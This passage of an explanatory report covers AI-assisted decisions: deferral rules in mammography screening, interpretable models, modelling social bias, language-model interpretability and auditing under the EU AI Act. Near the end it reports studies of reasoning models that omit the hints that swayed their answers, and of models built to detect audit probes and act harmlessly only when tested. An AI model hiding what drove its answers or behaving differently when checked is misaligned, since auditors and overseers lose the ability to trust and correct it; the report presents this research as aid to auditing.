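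If AI alone performs on a par with two radiologists, the cost rule would favour dropping the programme's last radiologist too. An earlier Swedish study by Karin Dembrower and colleagues found that it did, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. But Gommers said in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that the MASAI results do not support replacing professionals.

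One of the trial's figures supports her caution. The software flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. About 400 women therefore avoided a recall, and since the whole group had only 82 interval cancers, at least 318 of the 400 had no cancer diagnosed before the next screening. Recalling all of them would have raised the number of false alarms by around 40%. This does not refute Dembrower's result, because a programme without radiologists would probably choose a stricter threshold, but it shows that the radiologists in this trial still prevented many unnecessary recalls.

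The same reasoning can justify adding a check as well as removing one. MRI scans find more tumours than mammography but cost too much to offer everyone. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports on a Swedish study that used AI to select a smaller, high-risk group among women with normal mammograms.

### Where the cost rule goes wrong

The 3% chance of error in the easy case is the software's own estimate, and it may be wrong. Software is well calibrated if it is right about 97% of the time when it reports 97% confidence. If it is right only 88% of the time, the easy cases cost 12 each, twice as much as human review, and nobody finds out because the rule sends none of them to a person. Confidence estimates are least reliable for rare kinds of cases that barely appear in the training data.

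An organisation can guard against this by having people review a random sample of the cases the software would have decided. Reviewing 200 out of 10,000 adds only 0.08 to the average cost of a case. The sample should contain about 6 mistakes if the software is as good as it appears, and about 24 if it is right only 88% of the time.

Good average accuracy can also hide unfairness that appears only when software and people work together. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on 24,783 tweets, some of them hateful or offensive. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the software alone and 0.03 for a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the software deferred to this moderator according to confidence, the gap grew to 0.449. Their own method did not reduce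 it significantly. Testing the software and the moderator separately would not have revealed this increase.

Error rates also go out of date. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%. A hospital that installs the update will send different women to two readers, and the trial did not measure the outcomes of that change.

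Moving an AI system to a new setting can matter more than updating it. MASAI took place in one country with one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. In Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*, Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs a radiology AI company, doubts that Indian hospitals could easily repeat its results, because their equipment and image quality vary widely. Staff also change over time, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to adapt the deferral rule to such changes.

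The rule can change how people perform. The person's 10% error rate in hard cases was probably measured when easy cases were mixed in. Once the software removes the easy ones, a doctor may have more time for each hard case, or may tire sooner and lose her sense of what a normal case looks like. If her error rate rises to 17%, the expected cost of referral becomes 21, and the machine should decide the hard cases as well. Managers should measure people's accuracy again after introducing the rule.

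In the MASAI trial, radiologists saw the software's risk scores, which were meant to make them more suspicious of high-risk images and quicker to dismiss doubtful findings in low-risk ones. The overall results suggest that this did no harm and may have helped. But it also deliberately introduces automation bias, making radiologists a weaker check when the software wrongly gives a low score.

Finally, someone has to estimate what a mistake costs. This is easy for a wrongly rejected invoice, but any figure for a missed cancer or a child wrongly taken from her parents will be controversial. Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. Suppose the machine's error rate is one percentage point higher than a human reviewer's, and each human review costs 4. Human review is then worth its cost only if an error costs more than 400. A hospital committee doesn't have to agree on the exact cost of a missed infection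 if its members all agree that it is well above 400, or all agree that it is well below.

Adding up costs also hides the fact that the hospital saves the 4 while the patient suffers the 100. Patients as a group may gain if the hospital spends the savings on them, but the patient whose infection is missed goes without a check that would have cost very little. Skipping the check is still justified under the rule, but a patient might reasonably ask who agreed to that.

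### Decisions that call for a person

Some people hold that a human should make certain decisions, such as whether to imprison someone or take away a child, whatever the error rates. Treating errors as more serious, by raising *C*, cannot capture this view. If the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person, *mC* is smaller than *hC* + *r* however large *C* is, and raising *C* only strengthens the case for the machine. People who hold this view therefore need a reason other than accuracy.

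Liu and Xu argue that if people give up control completely, it becomes unclear who is responsible for a bad decision. They would let AI do routine work such as data entry on its own, require supervision of moderately risky work such as content moderation, and leave the final decision to people where the risk is high, as with surgical robots. But someone can be responsible without taking part in each decision. When anti-lock brakes fail, the manufacturer can be held responsible, though no one approved that particular use of the brakes. Lawmakers could similarly hold a hospital's managers responsible for software they chose to install.

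Another reason is that people should be able to put their case to someone who can change the decision. A mother whose children the state wants to remove can tell a judge about circumstances that are not in the file, demand reasons and dispute them. Language models can now process her account and reply with reasons, so the argument for a human judge has to rest on the moral claim that she is owed an answer from a fellow human being who can understand what losing a child means and has to defend the decision in public. Many people find this claim convincing, but no experiment can test it.

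The reply is that worse decisions also wrong people. Suppose judges decide 1,000 such cases and get 10% wrong, while a machine would get 6% wrong. Insisting on judges then leads to 40 more wrong decisions, in which children needlessly lose their parents or stay in danger. These families also have a serious complaint, which is easy to overlook because nobody can tell which 40 they are. Human judgement may also be biased. Madras and colleagues point out that if a doctor's decisions disadvantage some group, a less biased model should probably defer to the doctor less often on that group's cases.

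This reply deserves more weight when errors can be measured. It seems close to decisive for mammograms, because a tumour is either present or not, and a woman whose cancer was missed gains little from knowing that a human missed it. Sentencing, however, depends partly on what the defendant deserves, and no later event reveals the right answer. Researchers can measure whether a defendant was arrested again, but that is only a proxy. A machine that predicts rearrest more accurately has not been shown to make better sentencing decisions, so keeping the judge may not lead to worse ones.

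Institutions can sometimes respect both concerns, for example by letting the machine decide first and giving anyone affected the right to a new decision by a person. If one person in twenty asked for this, it would add only 0.2 to the average cost of a case. But those who most need a hearing may be the least able to ask for it, as happened with many people who were given false benefit debts.

Another way is to let software grant requests but not refuse them. A benefits agency could approve clear applications automatically and require an official to decide every refusal and every demand for repayment. The software's mistakes would then mostly cost the agency money rather than deprive families of income. The agency would need enough staff to consider the refusals properly, an expense Australia's government avoided when it automated its debt notices.

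## What is modelling bias, and how can it make a system easier to inspect?

"Modelling bias" can mean two ways of putting assumptions into a model. The first is inductive bias, the assumptions that make a model prefer some patterns over others, which has nothing to do with prejudice. The second is an explicit model of social bias, which is a testable account of how unfair treatment has shaped the data. An official reviewing a refused benefit claim can make better use of the software's result if she can see which assumptions produced it.

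AI100's *SQ12. Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021) considers whether engineers should build expert knowledge into a system or let it learn from data. The panel supports the use of inductive bias, but it treats the question as a matter of performance and does not argue that built-in knowledge makes a system easier to inspect. That argument comes mainly from researchers working on medicine and criminal justice. The panel discussed the racial bias of the care-management software under a separate question about dangers.

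### Why every learning system needs assumptions

Suppose a hospital records three yes-or-no facts about each patient: fever, confusion and low blood pressure. These facts can combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for labelling each combination "high risk" or "low risk". If the hospital has seen only six of the eight combinations, four of those rules fit its records perfectly. For each combination it has not seen, two of the four predict high risk and two predict low risk.

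More records of the same six combinations would not help. To make a prediction about a new combination, the software has to favour some of the four rules for a reason that is not in the data, such as an assumption that low blood pressure never makes a patient safer. Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner without any such bias can only repeat what it has already seen. With 30 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are more than a billion possible combinations, so nearly every patient will have a new one.

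Developers cannot avoid assumptions, but they can choose which ones to make and where to put them. A convolutional network, a common type of model for images, treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. This assumption is very useful, but a radiologist can't learn from it which patterns the network associates with cancer. Other assumptions are about the patients, and a doctor can dispute those.

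| Assumption | Example in sepsis software | What a doctor could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Only 5 of 200 measurements affect the score | Whether the five leave out something important, such as recent surgery |
| Monotonic relation | The risk never falls as body temperature rises | Whether the relation really runs in one direction |
| Additive structure | Each measurement adds its own points, whatever the others are | Whether one measurement changes what another means |
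| Causal graph | Infection and pain can each raise the heart rate | Whether a cause is missing, or an arrow points the wrong way |

The assumption about temperature is wrong, because some patients with sepsis have an abnormally low temperature. A doctor who read the assumption would probably notice the mistake immediately. If a neural network had learned the same mistake from its data, the mistake would be spread over thousands of numbers that she could not interpret.

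Additive structure makes a model much shorter. With ten yes-or-no facts, an unrestricted model could need a separate number for each of 1,024 combinations. An additive model needs eleven numbers, one for each fact plus a starting value, and a hospital committee could discuss them all in an afternoon. However, an additive model cannot represent that two drugs are each safe alone but dangerous together, unless its developers add a twelfth number for the pair.

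A causal graph is a stronger assumption than the other three because it implies what will happen when somebody intervenes. If a nurse gives a painkiller, the patient's heart rate may fall. Software that has only learned that a fast heart rate goes with sepsis will then lower its estimate of the sepsis risk. A model with an arrow from pain to heart rate and a record of the painkiller can attribute the fall to the drug.

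### The asthma error in a pneumonia model

The best-known case for readable models comes from a 1990s project on pneumonia, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project tried to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But another method, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read, and according to one of them, asthma lowered a patient's risk.

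Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule correctly described the data. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the treatment that kept their death rate low.

An invented scoring table shows how a reader could find such an error. The hospital admits anyone with 4 points or more.

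| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Over 65 | +2 |
| Low blood pressure | +3 |
| Confusion | +2 |
| Asthma | −2 |

A 70-year-old with low blood pressure scores 5 and goes into hospital. If she also has asthma, she scores 3 and the hospital sends her home. A doctor who reads the table will probably object to the last row, which subtracts 2 points for asthma. Changing that −2 to 0 brings her score back to 5.

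The right number of points for asthma may well be above zero, but it can't be determined from the hospital's records, because almost all the asthma patients in them received intensive care. Doctors would have to set the number using other evidence. Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model wouldn't be safe either, because if the records also show who uses an inhaler, the model could give inhaler users the negative points instead.

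Ordinary testing would not have exposed the error, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so the −2 would have improved the software's test score. The software needed some account of why these patients survived. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) lists detecting and using causality among the field's important open challenges.

The team in the 1990s could have corrected the asthma pattern they had found in the neural network, but the network might have learned others that nobody had noticed. So they decided not to use it on patients and chose a simpler, less accurate model instead.

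Caruana and his colleagues showed that choosing a readable model no longer had to mean giving up so much accuracy. Their model adds up a separate curve for each measurement, plus a limited number of terms for pairs of measurements, and doctors can look at every curve. To compare it with other methods, they measured the probability that a patient who died had received a higher risk score than one who survived. Guessing would give 0.5. Their model reached 0.858, and a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees and is hard to read, reached 0.846. The new model again gave asthma patients a lower risk, but this time doctors could see the error and change it.

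### Do readable models lose accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommended this approach more generally. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that courts and hospitals should use interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. A black box is a model whose calculation people cannot follow, because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret.

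Many companies try to make a black box acceptable by adding a second, simpler model that explains its results. Rudin objects that these explanations must sometimes be wrong, because a simpler model that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary. If the two match in 90% of cases, one person in ten gets an explanation that doesn't fit the result. For images, the explanation is often a map of the parts that affected the answer. Rudin shows a picture of a husky for which the maps for "husky" and "flute" look almost the same.

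Her main example of an alternative is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, or if a defendant of any age has more than three previous offences. The rules were about as accurate on the county's data as COMPAS, the secret commercial score at issue in the *Loomis* case.

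Anyone can check how the rules apply to a particular defendant. A 40-year-old whose record wrongly lists four earlier offences instead of three can see that the error changed his result. Anyone can also see that the rules flag every 19-year-old man, including those who have never committed an offence, which a court might well find unacceptable. COMPAS might treat young men similarly, but a defendant would have no way to find out.

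Rudin denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. When each column of the data has a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure, many quite different models often predict about equally well, and she argues that at least one of them is likely to be simple. The pneumonia results support her. But a simple model may not exist in every case, and developers may have to work hard to find one when it does.

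Rudin's case is weaker for images, sound and text. A single pixel of a mammogram means nothing, so a table of points for pixels would be useless to a radiologist. She proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of stored ones, so a user can see, for example, which stored beak it matched to a new bird's beak. This is an improvement, but the user still can't see how the network computes similarity, and its measure of similarity may differ from the user's.

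Even when a readable model does lose some accuracy, the loss measured in a test may be misleading. Suppose a black box gets 5.0% of 10,000 patients wrong and a readable model gets 5.2% wrong, which is 20 more mistakes. If the black box also contains an error like the one about asthma, and 100 patients are harmed once the hospital acts on it, the readable model is a much better choice, even though the test results don't show that harm. Nobody can say how common such hidden errors are without inspecting the models, so Rudin and her critics have no figure that would settle their disagreement.

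### Sutton, Brooks and SQ12

The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that human knowledge belongs in a model at all. In a March 2019 blog post, Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use a lot of computation have proved the most effective "by a large margin". AI100 recounts his evidence. Championship-level chess and Go programs contain no strategies specific to those games. In speech recognition, statistics gradually replaced linguistics, and in computer vision, learning from data replaced hand-designed procedures.

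Rodney Brooks, a founder of behaviour-based robotics, replied that all of these successes had needed "substantial amounts of human ingenuity". He and Sutton are partly talking about different things, because Sutton is concerned with how much human knowledge the finished program contains and Brooks with how much human thought went into making it. For example, engineers may need to be very inventive to build a Go program that contains no Go strategy.

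The panel described the disagreement as a pendulum. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers such as Herbert Simon tried to build general problem-solvers. In the 1980s, expert systems with hand-written knowledge easily outperformed them. In the 2010s, more data and faster processors put general methods ahead again. The panel expected another swing because deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, seemed to be reaching several limits. Processors were no longer doubling in power every two years or so. Models could not keep growing at their current rate, with GPT-3 in 2020 more than ten times the size of the largest language model before it. Image systems were so brittle that changing a single pixel could make them mistake a bus for a banana.

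The panel concluded that the answer probably lay somewhere in between, and that the dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end". It thought the most progress in the following decade might come from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. Its example was Dr. Fill, a program that combined deep learning, older AI methods and some knowledge of crosswords to win the 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament.

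Five years later, Sutton's side of the argument about performance has held up better. Smith notes that the 2026 panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI. The limits that the 2021 panel saw were real, but companies got much further before reaching them than the panel suggested. According to Constantin (2026), in the *Stanford AI100 report*, the new panel is looking to better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning for further progress.

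This could be read as a late version of the swing back to human knowledge that the 2021 panel predicted. Better algorithms would support Brooks's view, because people still mostly have to invent them. Longer reasoning fits Sutton's view at least as well as Brooks's, because it is another general way of using computation. None of these changes necessarily makes a model easier to read. A small neural network with 100 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, is as hard to read as a large one.

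One limit the panel identified, a shortage of cases, still matters a great deal for decision support. Its example was heart-lung transplants, of which surgeons had performed only a few hundred worldwide. With so few cases, as with the hospital that had seen six combinations of symptoms, the data rule out very little, so the prediction depends mostly on the assumptions. A large language model can bring in knowledge from the medical literature instead, but then the assumptions come from millions of documents, and a surgeon can't list them.

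Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), a neurosymbolic system, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its language model suggested extra points and lines, and a logical engine worked out each step of the proof, so a mathematician could check the result without knowing how the model chose its suggestions.

A more radical experiment leaves out neural networks altogether. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, self-published, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program built for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by built-in pattern-matchers for what its developers call core knowledge. A person can read every program it finds. It also keeps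 several candidate answers, so its user can see which other explanations fit the examples.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which Case and Danger say was better than either system alone. AlexNot's own score is low, and large commercial models solve far more of these puzzles, though with far more computation. The result does make it more plausible that built-in assumptions can replace some data and computation, at least on small puzzles. Case and Danger do not want a return to purely symbolic AI. Their combined system is only partly readable, because its neural half is a black box.

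A second version of AlexNot may be closer to what a hospital or a bank needs. It searches short, noisy series of measurements for differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. Case and Danger report that it rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business. An expert can compare such an equation with what she knows about the process and reject it if, for example, it lets a population fall below zero.

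### Writing unfair treatment into the model

None of these assumptions deals with data distorted by unfair treatment, so developers also need an explicit model of social bias. The care-management software that Obermeyer and his colleagues studied is a good candidate for such a model, because its target, medical cost, depended on access to care as well as on need. In the simplest model, recorded cost equals need multiplied by access, where access is 1.0 for a patient who gets all the care she needs.

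| Patient | Need | Access | Recorded cost | Cost ÷ access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 10 |

If the programme accepts patients with a cost of 9 or more, it takes A and excludes B, although they are equally ill. Dividing each patient's cost by access gives 10 for both, so both get a place.

The original software also contained the assumption that access was 1.0 for everybody, but nobody had to defend it because it wasn't written down. Once the equation includes access, a critic can ask where the 0.8 comes from and whether it is still correct.

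The hospital cannot get the figure from the cost records alone. A cost of 8 could mean a need of 8 with full access, a need of 10 with an access of 0.8, or a need of 16 with an access of 0.5. To tell these apart, the hospital has to measure need separately, for instance by thoroughly examining a random sample of 500 patients, including people who rarely see a doctor. If patients like B have an average need of 10 and an average cost of 8, their access is about 0.8.

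If the hospital could examine everyone, it could rank patients by need and would have no use for the equation. A model of access is therefore most useful when measuring need well is affordable for a sample of people but not for everyone.

The separate measure of need can be unfair in the same way as the costs. Suppose the hospital saves money by counting past diagnoses instead of examining people. Patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses, so the count might put the need of patients like B at 9 instead of 10. The hospital would then estimate their access at 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. A patient with a true need of 9.5 and a true access of 0.8 has a cost of 7.6. The equation would correct this to only 8.55, so the programme would still wrongly exclude her.

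An average for a group can also be wrong for individual members. Patient C belongs to the same group as B but has good insurance and lives next to the hospital. Her need is 8, her access is 1.0 and her cost is 8. Because her group and cost are the same as B's, the equation also estimates her need as 10, and she may take a place from someone who is more ill. A better model would estimate access from its causes, such as insurance, distance and whether a patient can take time off work. This would require more data and more assumptions that people could dispute.

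Causal graphs can extend this approach beyond a single equation. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and have more accidents. Members of one ethnic group also tend to buy red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars and ignores ethnicity, it overcharges this group. The graph has two arrows pointing to "red car", one from aggression and one from ethnicity. It shows that a red car is weaker evidence of aggression when its owner belongs to the group.

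Kusner and colleagues call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, with everything that follows from membership changed as well. In this example, the insurer overcharges because it leaves out ethnicity, which many people regard as the obvious way to be fair. It can't correct its prices without using information about ethnicity.

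Whether a prediction passes this test depends on the graph. Two analysts with the same data can draw different graphs, for instance because one believes that the group does drive more aggressively. The data cannot always show which graph is right, but comparing the graphs shows where the analysts disagree.

### Readable assumptions can be wrong

An assumption can be visible for years and still do harm, as a formula for kidney function shows. From 2009, many American laboratories used a published equation to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filtered the blood. It multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which made the kidneys look healthier. The developers added this factor because Black participants in their data had higher blood levels of creatinine, a waste product, than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

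In the United States, patients can usually start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their result falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would have been 18 without the factor got 20.9 with it, so he could not start until his kidneys got worse. An earlier equation, from 1999, contained a similar factor. A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology did not recommend an equation without race until 2021.

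The case supports readable models in one respect, because critics could identify the exact number they objected to, calculate whom it affected and demand its removal. But publication did not make anyone act, and the removal took over twenty years. The case is also a warning about numbers like the 0.8 for access. The kidney factor, too, adjusted for a difference between groups, and it treated everyone in a very diverse group as if they had the same bodies.

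Readable models may not help their day-to-day users either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with advice from a model. All the models gave the same predictions. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw the formula behind it. The display included either few or many apartment features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms.

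Participants who saw a formula with few features were better at working out what the model would predict for a new apartment. But the researchers found no sign that people followed the model more closely when its advice was good. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, such as one with far too many bathrooms for its size, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting it. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them, so they paid less attention to the apartment.

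The participants were ordinary people paid a small amount to price apartments, so the result may not carry over to doctors. They also judged one prediction after another, whereas the doctors who noticed the asthma rule reviewed the whole model before anyone used it and had time to compare each part with their medical knowledge. A hospital might therefore do best to give the full scoring table to the committee that approves the software, and to show the treating doctor only what is unusual about the patient. As far as is known, nobody has tested this combination.

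### What researchers can offer for language models

A committee cannot read a large language model the way it reads a scoring table, because the model has billions of parameters and hardly any of them mean anything on their own. Researchers have tried several substitutes for reading the parameters directly.

One way to inspect a system is to trace part of its calculation afterwards. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a second model that imitates Claude but uses parts that people can label more easily, then mapped which parts influenced each other as it produced an answer. In one test, they described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain on the right side of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check. Claude suggested disturbed vision. The map showed that parts associated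 with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active, although the researchers had not mentioned it in the question. When they suppressed those parts, Claude suggested a different symptom.

Intervening in this way gives better evidence than an explanation that merely sounds right, because it shows that the parts affected the answer. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each insight covered a single prompt. The map also has the weakness that Rudin identified, because it describes an imitation of the model, which can differ from the original.

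Another approach is to build in sparsity from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the connections were zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in a computer program with the same type of mark that opened it, the remaining connections formed much smaller circuits than those in ordinary models, and the researchers could follow them step by step. This is the closest language models have come to having an inductive bias chosen to make them easier to inspect. However, the sparse models needed far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, and matching quotation marks is much simpler than diagnosing sepsis.

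Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is much easier to read than a circuit. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether this text reveals what led to the answer. The researchers added hints to questions, for example that a professor favoured a certain option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. Written reasoning can still alert a reader to a problem, but the absence of a suspicious step is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

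The most practical option for decision support may be to give the language model only part of the work. Case and Danger sketch ways to get language models to turn themselves into hybrids with readable parts, but have not yet built one. A hospital could use a simpler hybrid. The language model would read the doctors' notes and fill in the facts the scoring table needs, such as whether the patient has asthma. Beside each fact, it would show the sentence it relied on. The table would then compute the score.

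This arrangement would lose any information the table has no row for, such as a nurse's remark that the patient looks grey. It would also allow a new kind of mistake, because the model might read "no history of asthma" and enter "asthma". But a nurse could find that mistake by reading one sentence, and the doctors would still decide how many points asthma is worth.

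## What does an outside auditor need, and what does the law provide?

A hospital whose doctors can read and correct a scoring table still has to show patients, job applicants and courts that the scores are fair, and its own assurance is not enough. An independent auditor can check whether the scores are fair, but only with the right information, and the law provides only part of it.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

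The 2021 AI100 panel distinguished explanation, which shows a person how a machine reached its result, from justification, which must show a whole community and its institutions that the result is consistent with their rules and values. The panel concluded that a system is accountable only if independent third parties can review how and why it acted and compare this with the rules that apply.

Suppose a hospital uses software to rank applicants for nursing jobs. A woman who gets no interview learns that the software deducted points for a three-year gap in her employment. Even if this explanation is accurate, she can't tell from it whether the deduction is lawful, whether it disadvantages women more than men, or whether nurses with gaps do the job worse. Similarly, Australian officials could have explained every averaged Robodebt bill with a single line of arithmetic, but the bills would still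 have been unlawful.

People can sometimes justify using a system without explaining how it works. If a large trial shows that a screening program finds more cancers without more false alarms, a health authority can defend using it even if nobody can follow the calculation. But when the results are bad, somebody has to find the cause, which is much easier with an interpretable model.

Explanations to individuals still matter, because the applicant may be the only person who knows that the gap in her record is a clerical error. AI100 also warns that people who lack information about a system may be unable to bring a legal claim against its decisions, in which case no court considers whether those decisions were justified.

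### What an audit needs

An auditor of the hospital's software would need six things.

| Need | In the hospital's hiring | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated standard | A limit on how far interview rates may differ between groups | The auditor can report numbers but not a pass or a failure |
| Decision logs | Each applicant's data, score and result, and the software version | Nobody can reconstruct a decision after an update |
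| Data about people | Applicants' sex and ethnicity | The auditor cannot compare groups |
| Access to the model | A way to submit test applications | The auditor may find a difference but not its cause |
| Outcomes | How well the nurses did their jobs | Nobody knows whether a high score means a good nurse |
| Independence | An auditor who chooses the tests and can publish the results | The hospital can commission a flattering report |

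Independence is probably the hardest to secure, since the organisation under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, cite a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the best-looking figures.

Most employers lease hiring software from another company, so neither the employer nor its auditor can normally inspect the training data or the model. A hospital that wants an audit would need to secure access to both in its contract with the vendor.

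### Auditing a ranking of job applicants

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people apply to the hospital, which interviews the 200 the software ranks highest. The auditor first writes down the standard, before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can choose one the software happens to meet.

Auditors in the United States commonly use the four-fifths rule. They calculate each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate, the share of its members who get through, by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination.

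Next, the auditor takes 50 applications from the logs, runs them through the same version of the software and compares the new scores with the logged ones. If the scores differ, either the logs or the version is wrong, and any further results would not apply to the system being audited. If they match, the auditor can count who got an interview.

| Applicants | Number | Interviewed | Selection rate |
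|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 88 | 22% |
| Women | 400 | 72 | 18% |
| Sex not stated | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The women's impact ratio is 18 ÷ 22, or 0.82, which meets the standard. But this comparison leaves out a fifth of the applicants. Suppose half of the missing applicants are men, and men received 30 of the 40 interviews given to this group. The hospital then interviewed 118 of 500 men and 82 of 500 women overall, and the women's ratio is 0.69. If women received 30 of the 40 interviews instead, they did slightly better than men overall, and the men's ratio is 0.96. The auditor cannot responsibly report a pass until a follow-up survey shows which figure is closer to the truth. Assume the survey confirms the figure of 0.69.

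The choice of measure also matters. If 260 of the 500 men and 240 of the 500 women scored above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.92, which looks reassuring but is irrelevant to a hospital that interviews only the top fifth.

To find the cause, the auditor changes one item at a time in real applications and resubmits them. Changing a woman's name to a man's makes no difference, but removing a career gap moves the average applicant up 90 places. Women have more gaps because more of them took time off to look after children, so the software disadvantages them even without data on applicants' sex.

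Audits can reveal that a system relies on strange criteria. AI100 mentions a résumé-screening tool for which the two strongest signs of future success were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse.

The auditor then asks whether nurses with career gaps do worse at work. The hospital has performance reviews only for nurses it hired, most of whom had high scores, so it may have to hire some lower-ranked applicants to find out. If career gaps don't predict worse performance, the hospital has no good reason to keep the deduction. If they do, the hospital may have a defence. The auditor can supply evidence for it, but a court would have to decide whether it is good enough.

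Finally, the hospital removes the deduction and the auditor ranks the same 1,000 applications again, because the software might still penalise the same women through another item, such as the date of their last training course. The auditor should also compare the ranking with the interviews that recruiters offer, in case the recruiters add their own bias.

### Explanations that mislead an auditor

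The auditor could use a ready-made explanation tool instead of changing applications one item at a time. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, explain a model's result without access to its inner workings. LIME, for example, makes many altered copies of one person's data, runs them all through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The facts with the largest numbers in the formula seem to have mattered most to that person's result.

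Many of these copies describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years of nursing experience. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this. They trained a detector to distinguish real people's data from the altered copies. Their system applied a discriminatory rule to the real people and a harmless rule to the copies. Because the explanation tools received mostly answers about the copies, they often reported that the fact used in the harmless rule was the important one.

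Volkswagen cheated in a similar way, with software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during the test. Regulators who tested the cars only in the laboratory measured their emissions there accurately, but the cars emitted more on the road.

The study doesn't show that companies practise deception, but it shows that deception is possible, which gives auditors a reason to treat an explanation as a clue to test. The interview rates in the example are harder to fake because they come from decisions about real applicants. A vendor could still falsify the logs, so an auditor might also ask some applicants what result they received.

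### What the EU's AI Act requires

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and courts. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Three of the Act's articles directly concern audits, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives their current wording.

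Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the Act lists what the logs must contain, including who verified each result. It has no such list for other systems, so a provider might record when the hospital's software ran but not everything needed to reproduce an applicant's score.

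Under Article 13, providers must make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and known risks, and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. But this information goes to the deployer, such as a hospital, and Article 13 gives people affected by the system, such as a rejected applicant, no right to see it.

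Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. In most cases the article does not require anyone to prove that these people catch errors in practice, so Green's criticism of unproven human checks applies here too. The Act is stricter about biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

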